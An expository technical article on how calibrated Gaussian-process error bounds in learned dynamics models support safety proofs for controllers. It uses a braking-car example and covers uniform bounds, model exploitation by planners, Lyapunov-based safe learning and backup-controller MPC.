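# Calibrated Epistemic Uncertainty in Learned Dynamics Models as a Basis for Safety Guarantees

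## What must a learned model promise before a safety proof can use it?

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to data, that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Engineers use such models to control robots, vehicles and industrial equipment whose behaviour they cannot derive exactly from physics. Every learned model is wrong for some states and actions, and a controller that relies on those predictions may cause an accident. One remedy is to estimate how far off each prediction may be. If that estimate is trustworthy, the controller can reject every action whose possible outcomes include an accident, and engineers can prove that the system stays safe with a stated probability.

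For a car that must stop before a wall, the *state* is its distance to the wall and its speed. The *action* is how hard it brakes. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "brake fully once the wall is nearer than 20 metres". The dynamics model predicts the distance and speed half a second later. Repeatedly feeding each prediction back in as the new starting point produces a *rollout*, here a predicted trajectory until the car stops. Researchers tend to call a dynamics model a *world model* when it covers a whole environment, and such models are often learned from images or video.

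The prediction can be wrong for two reasons. One is randomness in the system itself, called *aleatoric* uncertainty. Brakes and road grip vary a little each time, so two otherwise identical stops end in slightly different places. More data helps measure this variation but doesn't remove it. The other is lack of knowledge, called *epistemic* uncertainty. If nobody has ever recorded a full stop from 30 m/s on a wet road, the model is extrapolating, and a few test runs would shrink the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to handle in a proof because the data that would show the size of the error is missing.

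Control engineers have wanted guarantees of this sort for a long time. In *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) review a standard technique in which the controller computes the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first one, and then computes again. Engineers use it in robotics, chemical reactors, building control and power electronics. The controller chooses actions based on a predicted trajectory, and for a robot arm the textbook equations don't account for contact with the surroundings, errors in the assumed masses, or mechanical wear. Engineers are therefore interested in learning corrections to the equations and in bounding the error of those corrections. A second group, with a larger aim, proposes to verify advanced AI systems against a world model.

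### From an error bound to a safety claim

The guarantee is a chain of inferences, which the car example can illustrate with numbers. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and the model predicts that full braking slows it by 4 m/s every half second, a deceleration of 8 m/s². At that rate the car stops in 6.25 metres.

An error bound might guarantee that, in every state the car passes through, the true loss of speed is within 0.5 m/s of the prediction. After half a second the speed is then between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s. If the deceleration is steady within each half second, the car stops after 5.6 to 7.1 metres. These ranges are *reachable sets*, the sets of all states the system might be in after a number of steps. The next part of the proof checks the whole set against the safety constraint. If the wall is 7 metres away, the best prediction is that the car stops 75 centimetres short of it, but braking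 now still fails the check because the set extends beyond the wall. The controller has to start braking a little earlier.

Finally, the bound comes from finitely many noisy measurements, so it holds only with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.001. Everything after the bound is arithmetic, so the car is safe whenever the bound is true, and therefore with probability at least 1 − δ. This δ covers the whole drive, not each action separately.

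Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the condition that the model must meet as

‖f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)‖₁ ≤ βₙ σₙ(x, u) for all states x, all actions u and all n ≥ 0.

Here f is the true dynamics, μₙ is the model's prediction after n measurements, σₙ is the model's uncertainty about that prediction, and βₙ is a factor that scales σₙ up until βₙσₙ is a valid bound. The inequality must hold in all those cases at once with probability at least 1 − δ, which makes it a *uniform error bound*. A Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a mean and a standard deviation at every input, can supply such a bound under certain conditions, but the safety argument works for any model that satisfies the inequality.

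Other papers arrange the chain a little differently. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires the policy to stay safe under every dynamics function still considered possible. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Zeilinger, 2025) builds the reachable set from a finite number of dynamics functions sampled from the model. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the controller subtracts the error bound, computed at δ = 0.001, from the predicted next value and allows only actions for which the result still meets the constraint. The same paper tests one controller with three different bounds. The controller had the worst success rate with one older bound and did substantially better with the other two, even with little data. A safety proof therefore needs a bound that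 is true, but the bound must also be reasonably tight for the controller to complete its task.

### What the data cannot supply

Some parts of the proof have to come from outside the learning process. One is the safety constraint, since a record of distances and speeds doesn't show that the car must avoid the wall. Another is a safe initial policy, because the car needs one for its first drive, before there is any data to certify it. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that stabilises the system within a small set of states, and they stress that it is not safe elsewhere. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes a backup controller, a known safe region and a rough prior model of the system.

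The third ingredient, some regularity of the dynamics, is the one people argue about. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning is in general impossible without further assumptions. They give the example of a discontinuous system, where a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour.

In the car example, if the road is dry up to some point and covered in invisible ice beyond it, a thousand perfect stops just before the ice give no information about a stop one centimetre onto it. More generally, for any finite set of test stops and any spot where nobody has braked, some possible dynamics match every recorded stop but have no grip at that spot. If the true dynamics could be any function, the data can never rule these out, so the reachable set must include a car that slides into the wall, and no untried action can pass the check. Adding data does not help, because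 there will always be another untried spot.

The usual solution is to assume that the dynamics are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that the output cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the input changes. If the deceleration under full braking changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre of road, a measurement of 8 m/s² at one spot guarantees at least 7 m/s² up to two metres further on. The controller can then extend its estimates step by step into places it has not been. Berkenkamp and colleagues impose the same condition on the policies, so that the car and its controller together are also Lipschitz continuous. The assumption is false on the icy road, because braking changes too sharply at the edge of the ice. Whoever states the guarantee has to know from another source that the road has no such edge, or that the assumed rate is high enough to allow for it.

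### Average calibration and the planner that compares 1,000 actions

When people in machine learning call a model's uncertainty good, they usually mean that it is *calibrated*: events to which the model assigns a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define this for dynamics models. With S, A and S′ as the state, action and next state, and F⁻¹ as the model's predicted quantile for the next state, they require

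P(S′ ≤ F⁻¹_{S,A}(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Because S and A are random draws from a fixed distribution, the definition constrains only the average over that distribution, not individual cases. Suppose that one stop in twenty in the data happened on ice, and that the car always overran the wall on ice but never on dry road. A model that assigns a 5% chance of overrunning to every stop is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for telling safe stops from unsafe ones and dangerous to rely on when the road is icy. Malik and colleagues note that a calibrated model can still be useless, so they also ask that a model be *sharp*, with probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as possible.

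Calibration is still worth having. Recalibrating the model of an agent learning to run in a simulated benchmark let the agent match the best earlier result with half as many samples. But that is a gain in average performance, and a safety proof has to cover the particular action the planner picks.

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 braking actions, and the model gives a 95% interval for the stopping distance of each. Even if the intervals are calibrated, on average 50 of them will miss the true distance. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, about 25 of the true distances will be longer than their intervals allow. This would matter little if the planner picked an action at random, but it picks the one with the shortest predicted stopping distance, which makes it more likely to choose one of those 25.

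Suppose all 1,000 actions have a true stopping distance of 7 metres, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre. The smallest of the 1,000 predictions is typically about 5.4 metres, and its 95% interval extends up to about 6.4 metres. With a wall at 6.5 metres, the planner selects this action, whose interval lies entirely on the safe side, and the car hits the wall. The chance that the selected action's interval contains the true distance is about one in a hundred billion. In a real model, the errors of similar actions are correlated, which reduces the number of effectively separate comparisons and makes the effect milder, but the expected number of wrong intervals is still 50.

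Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 100 candidates with identical true values, picked the one with the highest measurement, and computed its ordinary 90% interval. Over 2,000 simulated data sets, the interval contained the true value 0.85% of the time. When one candidate's true value stood out by seven standard deviations, coverage was 88.8%. The ordinary interval is therefore least reliable when the options are nearly alike, as they often are when a planner searches among small variations of one manoeuvre.

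The solution is to require that all the intervals hold simultaneously, because then the selected one holds whatever the selection rule. For 1,000 actions, the simplest correction divides the 5% allowance among them, which widens each interval only from about 2 standard deviations to about 4. But a real brake pedal has a continuum of positions and the car a continuum of states, so the allowance can't be divided by counting. This is the second place where regularity is needed. If the errors at neighbouring inputs are related, a bound of finite width can cover infinitely many of them.

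Simultaneous intervals can be less reliable when the selection procedure picks the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues tested them with one true winner among the candidates. The corrected 90% intervals covered the selected value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the procedure selected the wrong candidate. The overall guarantee, "safe with probability at least 1 − δ", still holds because it covers all cases together, but the probability of safety may be lower when the planner has chosen badly.

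Even perfect average calibration is therefore too weak for a proof. So are other guarantees that hold on average over test cases, including those of conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can fall far below the nominal rate on cases singled out as interesting.

### Model exploitation

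In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a reward, *model exploitation* is a planner's tendency to choose actions where the model errs in the planner's favour. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model". The adversarial effect comes from the search for the highest score, not from malice or an outside attacker.

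*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes this idea. Write J_T(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under dynamics T. Two dynamics T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π), so that the two dynamics rank the policies in opposite order. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, apart from degenerate models that rate all policies equally, a model either reproduces the true ranking exactly or reverses some pair. This essentially rules out a model that fails to tell some policies apart but never reverses a pair. The result shows that a reversed pair exists, but not how serious the reversal is or whether a given planner will encounter it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which one can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

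Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, took published world models that predict the future in the feature space of an image encoder, and executed the planner's current plan after every round of search. In one task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences per round and refined its search around the best 30. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the plan's predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

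The effect is not universal. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. In the two-room task, the failing plans exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, so faulty data caused at least part of the worst behaviour. This explanation does little to help a safety proof, because nothing in the model's output revealed the fault. On the problems that the planner had solved at some point, its predicted cost was barely better than chance at separating failing plans from successful ones.

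Testing the model more carefully on held-out data would not necessarily have helped either. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies a similar case, in which the learned part scores rewards instead of predicting dynamics. One scorer had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's 256 proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. Another had a correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, while the planner searches elsewhere. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats better calibration as support for safer planning, not as proof of it.

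A planner can still favor actions that the model is too optimistic about, but a uniform error bound limits the harm because the true outcome stays inside the reachable set whichever action the planner picks. Bounds this strong tend to be wide, so it is tempting to tighten them. Berkenkamp and colleagues did so in their own experiment, in which a simulated pendulum with a weak motor had to stay upright. They found the theoretical value of βₙ too conservative for efficient learning and fixed it at 2. They acknowledge that the safety condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but no longer at all states jointly. The theorem therefore no longer covered the experiment, although the pendulum never fell.

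## How does a Gaussian process produce an error bound that holds everywhere?

A Gaussian process (GP) can supply the uniform error bound needed for a safety proof if the factor β multiplying its standard deviation σ is large enough. The theoretical β was too large for Berkenkamp and colleagues to use in their experiment because of how it is derived.

In a dynamics model, the input x combines a state and an action, for example a speed and a brake pressure, and f(x) is one coordinate of the next state. The car's state has two coordinates, distance and speed, so engineers would fit two GPs. After n measurements, the data are the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the outcomes yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is noise.

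### The mean and the standard deviation

The user of a GP first chooses a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that measures how closely the values of f at two inputs go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−s²/2ℓ²), where s is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a *length scale*. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are one length scale apart and 0.01 at three length scales. The predicted mean and variance are then

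μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

Here yₙ is the list of outcomes, kₙ(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured input, Kₙ is the n × n table of kernel values between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number, usually the variance of the noise. In the formula for the mean, kₙ(x) gives more weight to measurements near x. The inverse matrix discounts measurements that repeat one another, so ten readings at nearly the same spot don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. The λ term keeps the prediction from following the noise too closely. In the formula for the variance, k(x, x) is the variance before any data, and the subtracted term is the part the data remove.

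If k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, a single measurement y gives a mean of y/1.01 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 1/1.01) ≈ 0.0995 at the measured input. Many length scales away, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A prediction of 0 is a poor default for a car, so engineers often start from a physics model and use the GP only for the difference between that model and the car's measured behavior. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a known prior model, so its predictions far from the data return to that model.

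The standard deviation σ depends on where the car has braked but not on the outcomes yₙ, which don't appear in the variance formula. If one stop is very different from its neighbours, the mean moves, but σ stays the same unless the engineer refits the kernel. So although σ grows away from the data, as epistemic uncertainty should, it doesn't show whether the kernel is wrong.

### How a kernel measures complexity

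Each kernel determines a set of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). To build one of these functions, place copies of the kernel at some centres c₁, …, c_m, multiply each copy by a weight aᵢ, and add them up. The RKHS contains all such sums and their limits. The *RKHS norm* of a sum is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ).

A single copy with weight 2 therefore has norm 2 when k(x, x) = 1.

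The norm limits both the size of a function, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x), and how much it changes between two inputs, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)). With a squared exponential kernel of unit variance, a function with norm 2 stays between −2 and 2 and changes by at most 0.2 between inputs a tenth of a length scale apart. A finite norm therefore provides the regularity that the safety proof has to assume, and it rules out the example of the road with invisible ice. The error bounds need a number B with ‖f‖ ≤ B, and engineers rarely have an obvious way to find one.

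### A random function or a fixed one

The GP has two interpretations. In the Bayesian interpretation, f is a random draw from the prior, the distribution that the kernel describes. The formulas above then give the exact mean and variance of f given the data, if the noise is Gaussian with variance λ. In the frequentist interpretation, f is a fixed function and only the noise is random.

The failure probability δ means different things in the Bayesian and frequentist versions of the bound. In the Bayesian version, δ covers both the function and the noise, so if many cars were drawn from the prior, the bound would fail for at most a fraction δ of them. In the frequentist version, the car is fixed, and if its engineers repeated the whole learning process many times with fresh noise, the bound would fail in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. Safety proofs mostly use the frequentist version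 because an engineer has to certify a particular machine. A Bayesian guarantee can hold even if the bound is certain to fail for that machine, as long as the prior makes such machines rare. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) studies the search for the best input to an unknown function without trying unsafe ones, and it also uses a frequentist setting, in which the function is fixed and only the data are random.

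A frequentist can still use the GP formulas. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses a GP prior only to design the algorithm and does not assume that the true function was drawn from it. Here σₙ(x) measures how poorly the data cover x and is not a standard deviation, so a theorem has to connect it to the actual error.

### Two formulas for β

The theorem is the uniform error bound |f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙσₙ(x), which Chowdhury and Gopalan prove with

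βₙ = B + R√(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is the limit on the RKHS norm. R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The remaining symbol, γₙ, is the *maximum information gain*, the most that n measurements could reveal about f if someone placed them as informatively as possible:

γₙ = the largest value of ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) over all choices of n inputs.

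Some papers leave out the ½, so one has to check the definition before comparing formulas. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove their theorem only for λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the total number of rounds. Their formula also bases the width of the bound on the most informative data possible, even if the actual data were far less informative.

Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula that avoids both restrictions, which they derive from the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

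βₙ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

It holds for any λ > 0, and a computer can evaluate it directly from the inputs that the system has visited. (The formula as Fiedler and colleagues print it lacks an exponent of ½ on the determinant, but their next line is correct only with the exponent.)

Take the single measurement again, with λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.01. The determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, so

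β = 2 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 100) = 2 + √(4.62 + 9.21) ≈ 5.72.

At the measured input, the error bound is 5.72 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.57, compared with 0.20 under the common "two sigma" rule. Many length scales away, σ is 1 and the bound is 5.72. This adds no information, because a function with norm at most 2 stays between −2 and 2. A sensible controller uses whichever limit is tighter.

Both sizes look poor, but they are a large improvement on the β of about 321 that the first formula of this kind gives in the same example. That formula is from Srinivas and colleagues, and Chowdhury and Gopalan quote it as √(2B² + 300γₙ ln³(t/δ)), with t = n + 1.

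For a dynamics model with several coordinates, Vignola and colleagues divide δ among the coordinates. This raises β only slightly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. For the car, which has two coordinates, β rises from 5.72 to 5.90.

### Why the bound covers every input and every time

The error f(x) − μₙ(x) has two parts. The first, the *bias*, would remain even if the measurements had no noise, because the data don't cover every input and λ pulls the prediction towards zero. The bias is at most ‖f‖σₙ(x), and hence at most Bσₙ(x), which gives the first term of β.

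The other part comes from the noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most σₙ(x) · Nₙ/√λ, where

Nₙ² = εᵀ Kₙ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ ε

and ε is the list of noise values. The number Nₙ does not depend on x. A single random number therefore controls the effect of the noise at every input simultaneously, and nobody has to divide δ among infinitely many states and actions.

What remains is to show that Nₙ is unlikely ever to become large. The difficulty is that the car chooses where to brake next partly on the basis of earlier measurements, so the inputs depend on past noise. The proof deals with this by means of a betting game. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and picks a function g. At each measurement, the gambler's fortune is multiplied by exp(g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2). The car has chosen xᵢ before the noise εᵢ occurs, so the stake g(xᵢ) is already fixed, and the assumption on the noise implies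 that the multiplier averages at most 1. This is true for any rule that chooses inputs from past data. The fortune therefore never grows on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the gambler has at most one chance in a hundred of ever turning 1 into 100. (Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.)

No single g is suitable for every pattern of noise, so the proof averages the gambler's fortune over many functions g drawn at random from a GP. The average has a closed form:

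fortune after n measurements = det(I + Kₙ/λ)^(−1/2) · exp(Nₙ²/(2R²)).

It too reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. As long as it stays below 1/δ, taking logarithms gives Nₙ² < R²(ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)), and dividing Nₙ by √λ gives the second term of β. Chowdhury and Gopalan get their formula by replacing half the logarithm of the determinant with its worst case, γₙ. The extra 1 in their formula accounts for setting λ slightly above 1.

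In the one-measurement example, the inequality allows for noise of up to 3.7 standard deviations, while an ordinary 99% interval for one measurement would allow for only 2.6. The inequality allows for more because it must also hold at all later times.

### What adaptive data cost

The determinant grows as measurements are added, and it grows faster when they are far apart. Suppose the car in the example above makes 100 measurements. If they are all at the same input, the determinant is about 10,000, β is 6.3, and the error bound at that input shrinks to 0.06. If they are many length scales apart, the determinant is 101¹⁰⁰, β is 23.7, and the bound at a measured input is 2.36. That is looser than the 0.57 that the first measurement gave at its own input, and looser than the range from −2 to 2 known at the start. Because the theorem covers all times at once, the controller may keep the 0.57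 bound at the first input, but at the hundredth input it has no tighter earlier bound from the theorem to keep.

This looks like an artefact of the proof, because it seems odd that measurements far from a point should make the guarantee there worse. For inputs fixed before any noise occurs, known bounds grow only logarithmically with n. In 2021, researchers posed the open problem of whether bounds can grow this slowly when the inputs depend on past outcomes.

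*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows that the √γₙ growth in β, the multiplier on σₙ in the error bound, cannot be avoided in general. Any formula for β must grow at least on the order of √γₙ if it holds for every kernel and every rule for choosing inputs, and depends on the kernel only through γₙ and the dimension. The proof uses a kernel on a two-dimensional domain, the sum of a linear kernel in one coordinate, a, and a periodic kernel in the other, b. The true function is −Ba. The rule for choosing inputs sweeps 20 times through an evenly spaced grid of b values and sets each a from the noise in earlier measurements, to push the estimate at one preselected point in the wrong direction. For large n, the error at that point is at least a constant times (B + (R/√λ)√γₙ)σₙ with probability at least 6/11.

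Their selection rule is contrived, though, because it subtracts the true function from each measurement to recover the noise exactly, which a planner that is still learning the function can't do. The result also leaves open whether the same growth occurs with the squared exponential kernel, or the rougher Matérn kernels, on their own. So it rules out a much smaller all-purpose β, but it doesn't show that an ordinary braking controller needs the full β.

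### The Bayesian route

If f is a random draw from the prior, the growth disappears. The distribution of f given the data is the same whether or not the inputs depended on earlier outcomes, so the bound does not have to allow for bad selection rules.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, build a bound on this assumption. They lay a grid over the inputs, so that every input lies within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point the error is normally distributed given the data, and with M grid points they divide δ among them. Between grid points, they use limits on how fast f, the mean and the standard deviation can change. The result is

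|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) σₙ(x) + (L_μ + L_f)τ + √(2 ln(M/δ)) ω(τ) for all x,

where L_f and L_μ are Lipschitz constants of f and the mean, and ω(τ) limits the change in the standard deviation over a distance τ. A finer grid shrinks the last two terms at little cost, since M is inside a logarithm.

For the 100 separated measurements, on an interval 1,000 length scales long with τ equal to a ten-millionth of a length scale, the multiplier is 7.4 and the bound at a measured input is about 0.77 instead of 2.36. The theorem doesn't require B, but it does require L_f, and Lederer and colleagues show how to obtain from the prior a value of L_f that holds with high probability. Unlike the frequentist bounds, the theorem applies to a fixed number of measurements, so a controller that updates its model repeatedly has to divide δ among the updates.

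Lederer and colleagues also object that the RKHS assumption admits too few functions. The RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere. This excludes a friction curve with a single kink. They argue that the prior, by contrast, reaches all continuous functions. The criticism of the RKHS is fair, but the prior reaches a kinked function only in the sense that it can produce functions close to it. It gives the kinked function itself no probability, so a bound that holds for 99% of random draws can still fail for that function. A Bayesian therefore has to defend the claim that the car's dynamics are a typical draw from the prior, instead of defending a value for B as a frequentist must.

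### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tightened the frequentist bounds. The older formulas are looser than necessary because they scale both the bias term and the noise term by the same σₙ(x). In the one-measurement example, the bias term is Bσ = 0.20, although the bias at that input is at most 0.02. Far from the data, the noise term is too large. The mean there gives every measurement a weight near zero, so noise barely affects it, yet the formula multiplies the noise allowance by σ = 1.

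*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* uses separate terms for bias and noise. The bias term replaces σₙ(x) with a smaller quantity, obtained by subtracting the effect of noise. The noise term is proportional to the size of the weights that the mean puts on the measurements. Like Lederer and colleagues, the paper uses a grid to cover all inputs, but it does not assume that f is random. For the 100 separated measurements, with a suitable grid, its bound is about 0.84 at a measured input and 2.01 far away, compared with 2.36 and 23.7 from the older formula.

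The paper compares the bounds on up to 1,000 randomly placed measurements, in one to three dimensions and at three noise levels. The new bound was smaller than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and its relative advantage grew with the dimension. Another older bound was up to 7.5% smaller than the new one when data were scarce but worsened quickly as data accumulated. The paper assumes that the inputs are fixed rather than chosen in response to noise, a setting where logarithmic growth was already known to be possible. This assumption excludes a controller that picks its own data.

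Other researchers assume a hard limit on the noise instead of treating it as random. If the noise can never exceed 0.3, one measurement determines f to within 0.3 at that input, with no δ involved. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound of this kind for functions with several outputs and illustrates it on an example inspired by quadrotor dynamics. The bound has the same structure as the classic GP bounds, so engineers can insert it into existing controllers. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) instead limits the total energy of the noise, roughly the sum of its squares. Its method computes a GP-like interval for each value of a noise parameter and keeps the tightest upper and lower limits. The two limits can come from different parameter values, so the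 final interval need not be symmetric around any one prediction.

Computation is another obstacle, because the matrix in the GP formulas has one row per measurement. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the kernel with a finite set of trigonometric functions and proves an error bound for use in predictive control. It has the same form as the bound for a full GP, plus a term for the part of f that the finite set can't represent. The bound still requires an upper limit B on the RKHS norm.

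## How is the error bound used to keep a system safe while it learns?

A uniform error bound limits the error of a single prediction, half a second ahead in the car example, but a system that learns has to stay safe for as long as it runs. It also has to visit states where the bound is still wide, because only measurements there can tighten it. Researchers have proved safety under these conditions in several ways. Some proofs cover every step of a run, while others bound only a cost averaged over many runs.

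### A function that must fall at every step

Control engineers often prove safety with a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. Suppose the controller lowers v at every step from every state where v(x) is at most some number c. The system then can't leave this set of states, since v would have to rise above c, and it eventually reaches the goal. Such a set is called a *region of attraction*. Proving safety for all future steps therefore only requires checking one step from each state in the set, and the error bound covers one-step predictions.

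Berkenkamp and colleagues use the bound to compute the worst value that v could take after the next step, and require that even this value be lower than the present one. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so they check a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point x, with the action u = π(x) that the policy π picks, the test is

v(μₙ(x, u)) + L_v βₙσₙ(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, where L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

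The margin L_Δv τ covers the states between grid points. L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. Moving x by τ changes v(x) by at most L_v τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π τ, so the next state moves by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and v at the next state changes by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ.

Suppose the state is a single number x, the goal is 0, v(x) = |x|, all Lipschitz constants are 1, and τ = 0.04. Then L_Δv is 3 and the margin is 0.12. The system is at x = 1, and the model predicts a next state of 0.3 with an error bound of 0.57, computed earlier from a single measurement. The upper bound on v at the next state is 0.3 + 0.57 = 0.87, which is below the threshold of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, so the action passes. If the engineer had assumed an RKHS norm of up to B = 2.5 instead of 2, the same data would give a β of 6.22 instead of 5.72, an error bound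 of 0.62 and an upper bound of 0.92, and the same action would fail.

Every grid point in the set has to pass. At x = 0.5, with a predicted next state of 0.15 and the same error bound, the upper bound is 0.72 and the threshold is 0.38, so the point fails. The model therefore has to be more accurate near the goal than far from it. Within 0.12 of the goal, no model could pass, because the threshold there is negative and v can't be below zero. The algorithm counts the initial policy's actions in the initial safe set as passing from the start, so close to the goal the proof depends on the assumption about that policy.

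The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest c for which all grid points pass, which certifies the region where v is at most c. Inside that region, it measures the state-action pair with the widest interval among those whose upper bound on v at the next state is at most c. The next state then lies in the region, and the current policy can bring the system back. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region certified during learning lies inside the true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that, after finitely many measurements, the algorithm certifies at least as much as a benchmark that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of v to within a small tolerance. The proofs assume deterministic dynamics with noise only in the measurements, so they don't cover random disturbances such as gusts of wind.

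Finding the best policy exactly is intractable, so the practical version improves a policy by gradient descent and then computes the region for the new policy. If the region shrinks, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. In the pendulum experiment, the starting model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the estimated region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the controller performed much better. As the first section explained, the theorem does not cover this run because β was fixed at 2. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates, and a pendulum has only two.

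### Planning with a way back

A controller can avoid the grid by checking only the states that its current plan could lead to. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) do this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. Their method doesn't need a Lyapunov function, but it assumes that engineers can supply a safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it, such as one that holds a car at low speed in the middle of its lane. They concede that such a region and controller are difficult to find for general systems.

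The controller starts from the known current state and computes an ellipsoid that must contain the next state. From that ellipsoid it computes another for the state after that, and so on to the end of the plan. At each step it replaces the known physics model with a linear approximation around the ellipsoid's centre, because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into an ellipsoid. It then enlarges the result to allow for an error in each coordinate of up to

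βₙσₙ + L_∇h r²/2 + L_g r,

where r is the largest distance from the centre to any point of the ellipsoid. The term βₙσₙ is the GP's error bound at the centre. L_∇h limits how fast the slope of the physics model changes, so L_∇h r²/2 covers the error of the linear approximation. L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the learned correction, and L_g r covers the change in that correction away from the centre.

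These ellipsoids would be narrower if errors at successive steps were independent, because independent errors partly cancel. Epistemic errors are correlated, because the dynamics are one fixed function and the model's errors at neighbouring speeds are mostly the same. An error at one step also changes the state from which the next step starts, and therefore the next error. Suppose the model predicts that gentle braking removes 1 m/s every half second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Over 16 steps, independent errors would add up to a standard deviation of √16 × 0.1 = 0.4 m/s. But if the brakes are worn in a way that the data don't show, every step is off in the same direction, and an error of 0.1 m/s per step adds up to 1.6 m/s.

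The uniform bound lets Koller and colleagues avoid assuming independence between steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is within the bound at every state the system reaches, so the ellipsoids contain the true trajectory at all steps jointly.

The ellipsoids containing the possible states can grow quickly, though. If each step multiplies existing deviations by 1.2 and adds 0.1, a deviation that starts at zero can reach 0.74 after five steps and 2.6 after ten. Koller and colleagues therefore make each planned action depend on how far the state has drifted from the ellipsoid's centre. If this feedback lowers the multiplier from 1.2 to 0.8, the deviation never exceeds 0.5.

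The controller accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid meets the constraints and the last one lies entirely within the safe region. It carries out the first action and then plans again. If it finds no acceptable plan, it follows the rest of the old one and then hands over to the backup controller. The system therefore always has a checked plan for returning to the safe region. By induction, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system that starts in the safe region satisfies its constraints at every step. As with the Lyapunov method, the proof assumes deterministic dynamics.

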